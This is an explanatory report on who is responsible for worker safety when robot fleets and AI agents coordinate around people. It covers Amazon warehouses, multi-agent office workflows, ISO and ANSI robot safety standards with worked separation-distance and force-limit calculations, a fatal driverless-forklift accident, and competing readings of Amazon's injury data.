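# Safety obligations of mixed teams where AI agents coordinate around human coworkers

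## What a mixed team of AI agents and people is

A mixed team is a group of several AI agents and one or more people whose work depends on each other's. An AI agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal someone has given it. Some mixed teams work in warehouses, where robots bring shelves to a person who takes items off them. Others work in offices, where programs write code or research reports and a person checks the results. The agents coordinate mostly with one another, and the person handles what they deliver. How fast and how safely the person works therefore depends on what the agents do as a group, and the person often has little say in that.

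### A picking station

In a conventional warehouse, the picker, the worker who collects items for customer orders, walks to the shelves. Searching and walking take up 70% of a picker's working time, according to *Efficient order picking methods in robotic mobile fulfillment systems* (2019). In a robotic mobile fulfilment system, robots bring the shelves to the picker, who stays at a station. Merschformann, Lamballais and colleagues (2018) describe how this works in *Decision Rules for Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems*. A robot drives under a movable shelf unit, called a pod, lifts it, and carries it along one-way aisles to a waiting area beside the station. When the pod reaches the front of the queue, the picker, who works on several orders at once, takes out the items needed and puts them into bins. The robot then carries the pod back to storage or on to another station, and the next pod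 moves up.

The fleet manager is the software that assigns tasks and routes to the robots. Merschformann and colleagues divide the decisions behind each delivery into four steps: which orders go to which station, which pod to bring and where to put it afterwards, which robot makes the trip, and which path it takes to avoid collisions and deadlocks, in which robots block one another. If central software plans every path, the individual robot chooses very little, and most of the decisions that make the fleet an "agent" happen in the fleet manager.

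The simulation assumes a constant backlog, so the picking stations are always full. As soon as a picker finishes an order, the software assigns another. One aim was to find how many robots and stations it takes to give pickers "a near continuous supply of pods". That is a sensible goal for a warehouse, but it means pickers no longer walk between reaches and lose the pauses that walking gave them. No human pickers took part in the study, so it shows where pressure on a person could come from but doesn't measure its effects.

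Other software measures the picker's rate. Globeistan's *Ruthless quotas at Amazon are permanently maiming employees*, a reprint of an older investigation, describes a worker named Dixon who had to scan a new item every 11 seconds. A program called ADAPT processed the scans, which managers could follow in real time. Dixon said that workers who missed the target got a written warning and eventually lost their jobs if they did not improve. Amazon defended its tracking in Digital Trends, saying that many companies have performance expectations and that it coaches people who fall short of them.

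### The office counterpart

In an office, the agents are usually language-model agents, each run by a large language model and acting through software tools and messages. An orchestrator, the program or agent that divides a task among the others, takes the role of the fleet manager. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes an example from the AI company Anthropic. A lead agent analyses the user's request, works out a strategy and launches several specialised sub-agents, which search for information in parallel. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes the same arrangement for programming, with a lead agent that hands research, debugging and building to teammates working at the same time.

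People set the goal at the start and review the results at the end. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how an engineering leader at the company handled a large backlog. One set of agents read every item, checked whether anyone was already working on it, and gave each unowned item a complexity score. Another set wrote the code changes for items of low and medium complexity. At first people reviewed every decision the agents made. Later the agents sent people only the decisions that needed human judgment, and the leader gave the agents harder work.

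The reviewer is in roughly the same position as the picker, except that finished work arrives instead of pods. Anthropic advises treating human attention as scarce. Its teams have agents batch their questions and limit how many things each person sees at once, and some cap agents' daily work to keep the review queue sustainable. This is the company's account of its own practice, and it includes no measurements of anyone's workload. Still, some of its teams chose to limit agents' output even though the company sells agents and has good reason to want more output from them.

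### Who decides, and who can refuse

Warehouses also have software that decides where people should work. BloombergQuint described a program called AutoFlow that Amazon used to move workers between stations, with recommendations that refreshed every 15 minutes. In the spring of 2019, executives told the managers of one warehouse to rely on it. The managers could override a recommendation if they saw something wrong, but they were mostly told to leave it alone. At first AutoFlow overreacted to small shifts in demand, sending workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later, but it improved with time. The instructions to leave it alone made the managers' right to override worth little, and the workers never had that right.

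Amazon is now testing a faster tool of this kind. The software rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon calls those figures inaccurate and says managers stay in charge.

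Project Eluna, which Amazon announced in October 2025, puts an AI agent into the same layer. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes it as an assistant for site managers. It uses past and live data from across the building to anticipate bottlenecks and recommend actions. Amazon planned a first pilot at a Tennessee warehouse over the 2025 holiday season, starting with package sorting. Greenawalt's example questions include "Where should we shift people to avoid a bottleneck?" A human manager decides whether to follow Eluna's recommendation, but the workers who would be moved have no part in the exchange.

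The models that Amazon is developing for its robots leave the person out altogether. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, presents models that learn from the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots to predict how a fleet will move next. Four facts describe each robot: its position, its heading, its goal and whether it is carrying a load. A workstation is a location with a label, and the formulation has no variable for whoever stands there. To measure congestion, the delay that arises when many robots need the same space, the paper compares a trip's actual travel time with the time it would take if robots could pass through one another:

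congestion delay = (actual time − free-flow time) / actual time

A trip that takes 100 seconds and would take 80 on a clear floor has a delay of 20%. Delay is reasonable to forecast, but a fleet manager that minimised it alone would rate two plans equally whenever the robots lost the same share of time, even if one plan sent the picker a few pods at a steady rate and the other sent a large number at once.

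The table sets out the layers from the position of the human coworker.

| Decision | Made by | What the coworker sees | Room to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which orders and pods come to a station | Fleet manager and related warehouse software | The pod that arrives | None in Merschformann and colleagues' model, except by working more slowly |
| Which station a worker staffs | Staffing software and a manager | An instruction to move | The manager can override |
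| What rate counts as acceptable | The employer, with tracking software | The target | Slower work shows up as a missed target |
| How to divide an office task | Orchestrator, within roles that people agree | The plan, where the team works in shared threads | Can change the goal or the roles |
| How to do each part | Individual language-model agents | The output, and sometimes the steps | Can reject the output |

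The office reviewer has far more discretion than the picker, at least on paper. But rejecting work takes time, and the agents can keep producing more in the meantime. Warehouse staff may be gaining a little influence over individual machines. Dent (2026), in *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*, reports that people can now direct Amazon's Proteus robot in plain language, though that is far less control than having a say in how many pods arrive each hour.

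### How common these teams are

Amazon is by far the largest case. It announced its millionth robot on 30 June 2025, when the fleet was spread over more than 300 sites (Field Technologies Online, 2025). In October 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News* (Wilkins, 2026) put the fleet at over a million robots and the workforce at more than 1.5 million full- and part-time employees.

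Most of the machines in the headline number move shelves, pods or packages inside structured buildings, as BTW Media points out, and the hard part of picking often still goes to people. In a trial of Vulcan Pick, a robot that takes items out of storage, 90.9% of extraction attempts succeeded. But only 4,690 of the 6,561 requests it received (about 71.5%) ended in a successful extraction, because the planning software put some off and others failed for different reasons. A person working beside such a robot may get the awkward items that are left, which could well be harder on the body than the average item.

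Company announcements also may not show what staff actually work beside. Alongside Eluna, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms that combined three workstations into one and was meant to spare employees reaching and lifting. Greenawalt reported that in tests in South Carolina it could handle about 75% of the item types Amazon stores. TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026), citing Business Insider, dates the end of Blue Jay to January 2026. On 25 February Amazon added a note to its announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in operations, though the underlying technology would continue.

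### Three kinds of harm

Contact harm happens when a machine strikes or traps someone. It is the obvious danger where heavy robots share a floor with people, and it is the harm that robot safety standards chiefly address. Amazon says its Proteus robot moves heavy carts around employees in open areas of its sites, and *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) puts the robot's load at nearly 900 pounds.

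Bodily strain comes from pace and repetition. A picker who reaches, twists and lifts every 11 seconds through a shift can injure a shoulder or back even if no robot comes near. The robots contribute to the strain by keeping the work coming, but a log of near-collisions would not record this.

Mental overload sets in when a person has more to follow and decide than they can manage. The best figures so far come from a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their capacity. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. An extract in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) adds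 that firms are rewarding employees for building and overseeing complex teams of agents, in some cases based on how much text their models process. The survey asked whether people had ever felt this way, not how often or how badly. Those most at risk were also early adopters and the keenest users, so the number of agents may not fully explain their higher risk.

A measure that reduces one harm can increase another. If robots slow down near people to avoid contact but the hourly target stays the same, the picker has to make up the time.

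### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose that a blockage on the floor clears, six pods reach one station in quick succession, and the picker hurries through them and tears a muscle. Someone who asks who was responsible may want to know what caused the injury, which was probably a combination of the routes, the backlog, the rate target and the picker's own haste. They may also want to know whose job it was to prevent the injury, which may have been a shift manager, a safety officer, a program instructed to watch for pile-ups, or nobody. Or they may want to know who must answer for it in law. That is a duty holder, the person or organisation with a legal safety duty.

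The party that helps cause an injury may not be the one assigned to prevent it or the one answerable for it. A fleet manager can help cause an injury that no one had assigned it to prevent, and an employer can be answerable for an injury caused by another company's software. Giving an agent a safety task does not by itself relieve the employer of any legal duty.

Uncertainty about the roles of people and AI is already affecting decisions among people who build software with language models. For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. The interviewees were generally comfortable with a model that served as a tool under clear human control, but hesitated when it became more like a teammate. One user-experience researcher said that with a collaborator "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore".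 Some teams gave up on systems they thought capable because they could not make the roles clear. The interviews concerned accountability for design and product decisions, not physical injury, and the interviewees were builders, who have more chance to reject such an arrangement than a warehouse picker does.

### The question that divides the four views

The person who receives the combined output of a fleet of robots and agents can be harmed even when every robot stops in time and every agent does its own part correctly. People disagree about who or what should be responsible for preventing this. Supporters of certified machines would build each robot, and the controls that stop it, to a proven level of reliability. Amazon's view is that automation itself protects people, because robots take over heavy lifting and repetitive tasks. Supporters of pace limits hold that safety depends on restricting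 how fast employers can require people to work. Others hold that the agents themselves need explicit safety duties, including a duty to monitor the effect of the team as a whole.

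## The view that safety belongs in certified machines

People who hold this view think a worker's safety should depend on a few safety functions, such as a protective stop, that are simple enough for engineers to verify, and on a risk assessment of the site where the robots run. It should never depend on the AI that plans the robots' work. The robots will then stop before they hit anyone even if the planning software makes mistakes, including ones nobody foresaw.

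Michael Bearman made this case in July 2026 in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer at Vecna Robotics, according to MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk*, so this is a robot company's view. Bearman accepts AI for finding routes, learning from repeated trips and steering around congestion, but says it should not decide whether a robot stops short of a worker, keeps its distance in a tight aisle or continues in hazardous conditions.

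### The case for a separate safety layer

Engineers verify a safeguard by listing the ways it can fail and ensuring that each failure leads to a safe state, usually a stop. For example, a laser scanner on the front of a mobile robot measures the distance to the nearest object and triggers the brakes if that distance falls below a set limit. It needs no information about what the object is or where the robot was going. The robot also stops if a wire breaks or two duplicate circuits give different results.

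This work produces a performance level, a rating from a to e of how reliably a safety function operates. Level d, common in robot standards, allows on average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

Nobody can draw up a comparable list of failures for a neural network that recognises people. It may be right about millions of images and still miss a worker kneeling behind a cart, and its designers can't predict which scenes will cause a miss. Bearman compares this to a chatbot that makes up facts, except that the mistake now involves a 3,000-pound vehicle. The comparison is loose, because language models and vision systems fail in different ways, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Engineers can estimate how often the scanner and brakes will fail, and they have no equally good way to do this for the planner.

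That number applies to one function on one machine. A limit of one failure per million hours means about a century between failures for one robot, but a thousand robots running continuously reach a million hours in about six weeks. Most such failures would hurt nobody, since a person has to be in the way, and good equipment may do far better than the limit. Still, the rating doesn't measure a worker's combined risk from all the parts in a large warehouse.

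The approach also needs a robot with a safe state. A wheeled robot that loses power stops and stays put, but as Bearman points out, a two-legged humanoid, which may weigh up to 150 pounds, falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an attempt to build a certifiable safety system around a humanoid. Established methods worked for evaluating the sensors and the external controller, but not the robot's own reaction, because its stopping time depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride. The paper therefore claims no certified rating for the complete system.

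### ISO 10218 and the collaborative application

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for integrators, who fit a robot with tools, program it and install it for a particular job. The standard is split this way because a maker can test how fast an arm stops but doesn't know whether the customer will use it to stack boxes or weld car doors. The current edition came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

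The previous edition, from 2011, gave little guidance on people working next to a running robot. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added limits on speed, force and pressure in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions and shows that most of the specification's contents are now in Part 2. The formula for how far a robot must stay from a person is in Annex L, which is binding. The force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body are in Annex M, which is formally only guidance, although the main text refers integrators to it. Annex N explains how to measure contact forces, which integrators who rely on force limits now have to do.

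Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the ISO working group, reports in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the number of required safety functions in Part 1 has risen from a few to more than 20. Hartmann and colleagues list several of the new ones. A start/restart interlock keeps a stopped robot from moving again until someone deliberately restarts it. Monitored standstill checks that a robot with its power on stays still. Two others limit the time and the distance a robot takes to stop. Nelson Shea says the new edition spells out many requirements that a careful reader could have inferred from the old one. Even so, every robot maker has gaps to close before ISO withdraws the 2011 edition, probably in spring 2027.

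The new edition sets lighter requirements for small robots. A Class I robot has an arm weighing no more than 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 250 mm per second, and its safety functions need only reach performance level b. Any robot that exceeds one of these limits is Class II and needs level d, which the 2011 edition required for all robots. To guard against tampering and mistakes in software, makers must also protect safety settings with checksums, numbers that reveal whether anyone has changed a setting, and assess the risk of cyberattacks.

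The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", which covers the robot, its gripper, the object it handles, the program it runs and any supporting machines. An arm that can safely bump into someone while holding a sponge is dangerous when it holds a knife, and a blunt gripper that is harmless at hip height could injure an eye. Because the same arm can be safe in one application and dangerous in another, its maker can't certify it as safe to work beside, and someone has to assess the whole application.

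Part 2's requirements apply to whoever integrates the equipment, which is often the buyer. Nelson Shea warns that many companies do the integration themselves and wrongly assume Part 2 doesn't apply to them. Buyers who hire an integrator should receive a handbook describing the robot's limits and the conditions for using it safely. Hartmann and colleagues note that for an application that relies on distance, the handbook must give the stopping distances and the number of people involved.

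In these standards, "user" means the organisation responsible for running the robots, generally the employer. The people who perform tasks with the robots are called "operators".

### What changes when the robot moves around

ISO 10218 mostly covers robot arms. Part 2 excludes travel hazards when an arm is mounted on a driverless truck or mobile platform (ISO, 2025). The relevant standards for robots that carry pods and carts are ISO 3691-4 and, in the United States, ANSI/A3 R15.08.

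ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless industrial trucks, which according to ISO (2023) include autonomous mobile robots and "bots". It covers the vehicle and the system around it, which can include traffic control. A binding annex covers how to prepare the areas where the trucks run. People may share the floor with the trucks in an ordinary operating zone. A restricted zone is enclosed to keep out unauthorised people, and a confined zone is enclosed to keep out everyone. The standard does not apply to trucks made before its publication, so older trucks can stay in service without meeting it.

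TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains how the zones work under the previous edition of the standard. A truck with more than 500 mm of clearance on both sides and ahead can travel at its full rated speed while its person-detection system is active. If detection is muted, the truck may go no faster than 0.3 metres per second, and the area needs floor markings or extra warnings. The standard has 27 safety functions, and both braking and person detection must reach performance level d.

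An older European standard, EN 1525, only required the detector to send a signal that would let the brakes stop the truck. Under ISO 3691-4, the truck has to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, so an assessment must cover the sensor and the brakes together. But TÜV Rheinland notes that people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path are out of scope. They are excluded because no brake can stop a loaded truck in time if someone steps out right in front of it, though people in a busy warehouse step into aisles all day.

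R15.08 divides the duties among three parties. According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, Part 1 covers the robot as its maker produces it, Part 2 covers robots adapted to a particular job and site, including whole fleets, and Part 3 covers the user's responsibilities. Part 3 is new in 2026. ANSI explains that R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, also has a third part for users.

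| | Maker | Integrator | User (usually the employer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | ISO 10218 Part 1: the robot and its safety functions | ISO 10218 Part 2: the application, its safeguards and the handbook | R15.06 Part 3 in the United States |
| Mobile robots in the United States | R15.08 Part 1: the robot | R15.08 Part 2: the robots at a given site, including fleets | R15.08 Part 3: safe operation, risk assessment and handling of changes |

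Bearman says Part 2 of R15.08 makes warehouses carry out their own risk assessments before installation. But going by ANSI's description, the user's duties are in Part 3, and Part 2 would apply to a warehouse mainly when it does its own integration. Either way, somebody needs to look at the actual site, because a checklist that works for a new building is no use in a 40-year-old distribution centre with mixed flooring and columns in odd places.

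Bearman gives the example of a New Jersey fulfilment centre where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot was working as its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying. Following the two ISO standards might not have helped, because both exclude inherently dangerous loads, such as acids and molten metal, and an aerosol can might count as one. Somebody who knew what was on the shelves could have spotted the risk, which is a good argument for assessing each site.

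### How far away a robot must stop

Speed and separation monitoring is one way to protect people from a fast robot. The robot keeps far enough away that it can always stop before contact with a person. ISO calls this gap the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) gives the ISO/TS 15066 formula for it, which adds up everything that shortens the gap before the robot stops.

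Let vₕ be the person's speed towards the robot, vᵣ the robot's speed towards the person, tᵣ the time before the robot starts to brake, and tₛ the time it then takes to stop. For a robot that brakes evenly:

separation distance = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + vᵣtₛ/2 + allowances

The braking term has a factor of one half because a robot that slows evenly to a stop averages half its original speed. The allowances cover how far a hand or foot can get into the sensing area before the sensor reacts, and errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop.

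| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps walking until the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| The robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| The robot travels while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 m |
| Allowances for intrusion and position errors | assumed | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the same rule in terms of deceleration. For the robot here, which slows at 3.33 metres per second squared, that version also gives 1.09 m.

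The walking speed is set by convention. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 metres per second as the value to use when the person's speed is not measured. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports that ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safety sensors, uses the same figure for a walking person and 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand.

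More than half of the 1.09 m comes from the person's own movement. If the person stood still, which is roughly the case that ISO 3691-4's stopping requirement covers, the robot would need only 0.45 m. At 2.0 metres per second with the same brakes, the robot would take twice as long to stop, and the distance would grow to 2.12 m. By the same formula, a robot with a person 0.8 m away and still approaching could go no faster than about 0.65 metres per second. A warehouse that runs fast robots near people therefore has to give the robots a lot of space or accept that they will often slow down and stop.

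The inputs need as much checking as the formula. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* considers a robot arm with a top speed of 5 metres per second, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds. Using a stopping distance of 50 mm, it calculates a separation distance of 0.236 m before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position. An arm braking evenly from 5 metres per second would travel 250 mm in 100 milliseconds, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m. The 50 mm figure may be right for that arm if it brakes very hard at first or rarely reaches its top speed, but an integrator would want to measure it.

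### How hard a robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle by converting a limit on force into a limit on speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the quantities involved.

The starting point is the maximum force F that a given region of the body may take. The calculation treats that region as a spring with stiffness k. Pressing the spring until it pushes back with force F stores an amount of energy:

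maximum energy = F² / 2k

The collision must not deliver more energy than that. How much it delivers depends on the speed of the robot and on the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning how heavy each one behaves at the point of contact. Since both can move, the two masses combine into a single figure, m, that is smaller than either of them:

1/m = 1/(robot's mass) + 1/(body part's mass)

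The energy of the collision is mv²/2. Setting this equal to the maximum energy and solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

maximum speed = F / √(mk)

In an illustrative case, the force limit is 140 newtons, the contact stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre, and the effective mass is 40 kg for the body part and 10 kg for the robot arm. The combined mass is then 8 kg, the energy limit is about 0.39 joules, and the robot may move at up to 0.31 metres per second. Doubling the arm's effective mass lowers the speed limit to 0.24 metres per second. With the original arm, padding that halves the contact stiffness raises the limit to 0.44. Pressure has a separate limit, because a force that is harmless from a flat surface can cut from an edge.

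The formula describes what ISO calls transient contact, a blow from which the body part can recoil. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part against something and its motors can keep pushing after the first impact, so the integrator has to limit the sustained force as well.

The formula also helps explain why heavy mobile robots depend on detecting people. For Bearman's 3,000-pound vehicle in the same example, the permitted speed falls to about 0.14 metres per second, far below walking pace. Even that limit applies only if the person is free to move backwards and isn't standing against a rack.

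Svarny and colleagues tried both methods on one robot arm while a person occasionally reached into its workspace to replace an object. The arm's top speed was 1 metre per second, or 0.42 metres per second with force limiting. A camera and a neural network tracked individual parts of the person's body. In the arrangement that performed best, the arm ran at full speed until any body part came within a set distance, then slowed to the force-limited speed, and stopped only when the person's head got close. The task was a mock one, and the control system had no safety rating.

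The experiment suggests a drawback to keeping AI out of the safety layer. The scanners and light curtains typically used in industry detect only that something of a certain size has entered a zone. They can't distinguish a head from a hand, so they must treat every intrusion as the worst case. Richer perception could prevent many unnecessary stops. That would make the robots more productive, but whether it would also make people safer depends partly on how workers respond when a machine keeps stopping for no good reason.

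### A death at a bottling plant

In December 2015 a 45-year-old dock coordinator died at a water bottling plant when the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on him. The Washington State FACE Program, which investigates deaths at work, described the accident in *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), based on preliminary data.

When a forklift's sensors detected an object or person in its path, it stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, and other employees said that these "stringers" frequently set off the alarms. The manufacturer's instructions were to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle and to reset the machine by hand afterwards. If workers skipped the emergency stop, the forklift resumed its task as soon as the obstacle was gone.

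Investigators believe the man reached under the forks to pull out a strip of plastic without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling outside the area the sensor covered. Once the plastic was out of the way, the system reset, and the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

The sensor had detected an obstacle and the forklift had stopped, so the protective function worked as designed. But the design relied on workers to carry out an extra step after every alarm, even though a bit of plastic was often what set it off. People get used to such alarms and start taking shortcuts. The investigators didn't report how long a manual reset took or whether the man was in a hurry, so the case isn't evidence that time pressure played a part.

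They recommended that employers put the manufacturer's safety requirements into written procedures, train workers on the specific hazards, and use refresher courses and spot checks to make sure workers follow the rules. The forklift already carried signs warning people not to stand under the forks. All of these measures depend on people behaving correctly around a machine that restarts by itself.

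A supporter of certified machines can answer that the forklift was badly designed, and this is largely convincing. A restart interlock like the one ISO 10218 now includes for robot arms could have kept the forks up until someone deliberately restarted the machine. ISO 3691-4 has a clause on avoiding automatic restart, and it covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which ought to include workers pulling out plastic the quick way. But according to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition still allowed some trucks to restart automatically without person detection if there was enough clearance and a risk assessment found it acceptable. The outcome then depends on whether the assessor knows how workers actually clear a blockage.

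Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* that US injury records had no standard code for robot-related injuries. They also describe a worker who was moving a power cable when he bumped the remote control on his waist against a demolition robot, which then pinned him to a wall. That robot wasn't in emergency stop mode either.

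### Pace and the employer's risk assessment

The main objection to this view is that nearly all of these rules concern contact. The formulas cover how a machine moves near a body, but not the strain on a picker who works too fast. The site risks Bearman wants companies to assess are potholes, uneven floors, overhead obstructions and tight passages. Bearman mentions seasonal congestion, but as one thing that makes a warehouse unpredictable for a robot.

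There are some exceptions. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 2 of ISO 10218 now has an annex on stations where people load and unload by hand, which touches on ergonomics. Under the European Union's Machinery Directive, to which both parts of the standard are mapped, designers are to avoid letting the machine set the pace of work. But Hartmann and colleagues describe no calculation for pace like the ones for distance and force.

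A fast pace of work can also undermine the protection against contact. The separation distance of 1.09 m assumes the person walks at 1.6 m/s. Someone who is behind on a target and jogs at 2.5 m/s would need 1.45 m, so a robot that keeps only 1.09 m away might not stop in time. People in a hurry are probably also more likely to step sideways into a truck's path, a case ISO 3691-4 doesn't cover, or to clear a blockage without pressing the emergency stop.

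Supporters reply that the employer is responsible for the pace of work and should address it in its own risk assessment, alongside any legal duties that apply. A robot maker doesn't set the hourly target and may never learn what it is. A safety function also couldn't easily account for pace, because judging whether someone is tired or overworked requires the kind of interpretation that this view keeps out of the safety layer.

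Part 3 of R15.08 gives the reply some support. ANSI (2026) describes it as guidance for users on keeping risk acceptable, with an emphasis on assessing risk and managing changes to the robots' work and environment. A warehouse operator that doubles its fleet or raises its hourly target has arguably made such a change and should assess the risks again. However, ANSI's summary doesn't mention workload, and an operator could easily consider only collisions.

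The division of labour makes sense, but it leaves the employer with the harder problem. A robot maker can measure a stopping distance and compare it with a formula. The fleet management software, which controls how many pods reach a station, usually falls outside the certified safety functions. The employer has to judge whether the resulting pace is safe, and also sets the target.

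## The view that automation protects workers, and the injury data

Amazon and warehouse robot makers put more weight on the work robots take over from people than on protective stops, which keep a machine from hurting the worker beside it. If a robot carries the load, travels the aisles and reaches the top shelf, nobody strains their back or falls off a ladder doing those things. On this view, automation is the main safety measure, and a warehouse gets safer as it adds robots.

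### The tasks robots take over

Locus Robotics, a robot maker, says staff in many warehouses walk more than 13 miles in a shift. Amazon uses robots to take over lifting and reaching. Its Robin arm sorts packages, and its Cardinal arm stacks parcels of up to 50 pounds into carts. According to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), which relays a BBC report, Vulcan handles items at the top of storage units and close to the floor, which workers would otherwise reach from a ladder or in an awkward position. Occupational Health & Safety's *Robotic Solutions for the Three D's* (2026) describes such robots as "removing workers from the path of exposure without displacing them".

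Amazon calls its approach "prevention through design", meaning that engineers try to remove hazards before a building or machine comes into use. The main target is musculoskeletal disorders, the strains and sprains caused by repetition, awkward postures and heavy lifting. These disorders make up more than half of Amazon's recordable injuries. Software decides where to store goods so that people do more of their reaching between mid-thigh and mid-chest.

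The argument that automation protects workers depends on two claims. Hardly anyone disputes the first, that robots remove hazardous tasks. The second, that the work left for people is no more harmful than before, is much less certain, because pickers who no longer walk also lose the pauses between reaches.

Amazon has made one direct comparison, saying that its recordable injury and lost-time rates in 2022 were both lower at sites with robots than at sites without them. It gave neither the rates nor a list of the sites, so outsiders can't tell whether the two groups did similar work.

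### Amazon's injury figures

Amazon's recordable rate counts every work injury that needs more than basic first aid. Its lost-time rate counts only injuries that make someone miss work. The table gives the changes Amazon reported from 2019 to 2025, with the final year's change in brackets.

| | Recordable injuries | Lost-time injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | −43% (−14%) | −70% (−14%) |
| US warehousing | −39% (−16%) | −79% (flat) |
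| US courier and express delivery | −59% (−19%) | −81% (−28%) |

These are large improvements, and they seem to be speeding up, because a year earlier Amazon had reported a fall of just over 6% in the worldwide recordable rate. But the company doesn't separate sites with robots from sites without them. It has also spent money on training, inspections and better workstations, so we can't tell from the totals how much of the improvement came from robots.

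The choice of starting year also makes a big difference. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions that campaigns against Amazon's practices, analyses the records the company files with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Its report *Failure to Deliver* (2025) gives these rates per 100 full-time workers for Amazon's US warehouses and delivery sites. In a light-duty case, the injured person stays at work but can't do their normal job. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

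| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Other recordable | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.6 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The total fell by only about 10% in the four years from 2020. Amazon put its US decline from 2019 to 2023 at 28%. If the rate ended at the 6.5 in the table, it must have started at about 9.0, and nearly all of the fall came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted normal operations. The rate then rose and did not return to its 2020 level until 2023.

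The kind of injury changed much more than the number. Lost-time cases fell by more than half, while light-duty cases rose by over a third. Amazon can truthfully report a steep fall in its most serious injuries, and the unions almost no change in "serious" injuries (5.9 in 2020 and 5.7 in 2024), because the unions count both types of case as serious.

The 2025 figures are better news for Amazon than they may look. In US warehousing, the recordable rate fell by 16% while the lost-time rate stayed flat, so the improvement came from injuries that didn't keep anyone off work. These are mostly light-duty cases, which had been increasing. It is unknown whether robots caused the improvement. Amazon had promised to halve its 2020 rate by 2025, but another fall of about 16%, from 6.0, would leave the rate near 5.0, well above the target of 3.3.

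One of the unions' criticisms, that injury rates rose in 2024 at 396 of the 1,026 Amazon sites that reported in both years, is weaker than it sounds. Injury counts at a single site vary by chance from year to year, and sites that happened to have a good year tend to do worse the next. The 396 sites had started at 5.7 injuries per 100 workers, below Amazon's average, as one would expect if luck played a large part.

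### Comparisons with other employers

In 2024 Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers and other companies' warehouses had 3.0, by the Strategic Organizing Center's definition. Amazon objects to comparisons like this and says its warehouses should be measured against the average for workplaces with more than 1,000 employees, because the buildings it includes have 1,400 on average. It also points to its delivery operations, where its recordable incident rate was 6.3 in 2023 and the industry average was 9.7. It argues that its deliveries got faster while injuries fell because it moved goods closer to customers and didn't push people harder.

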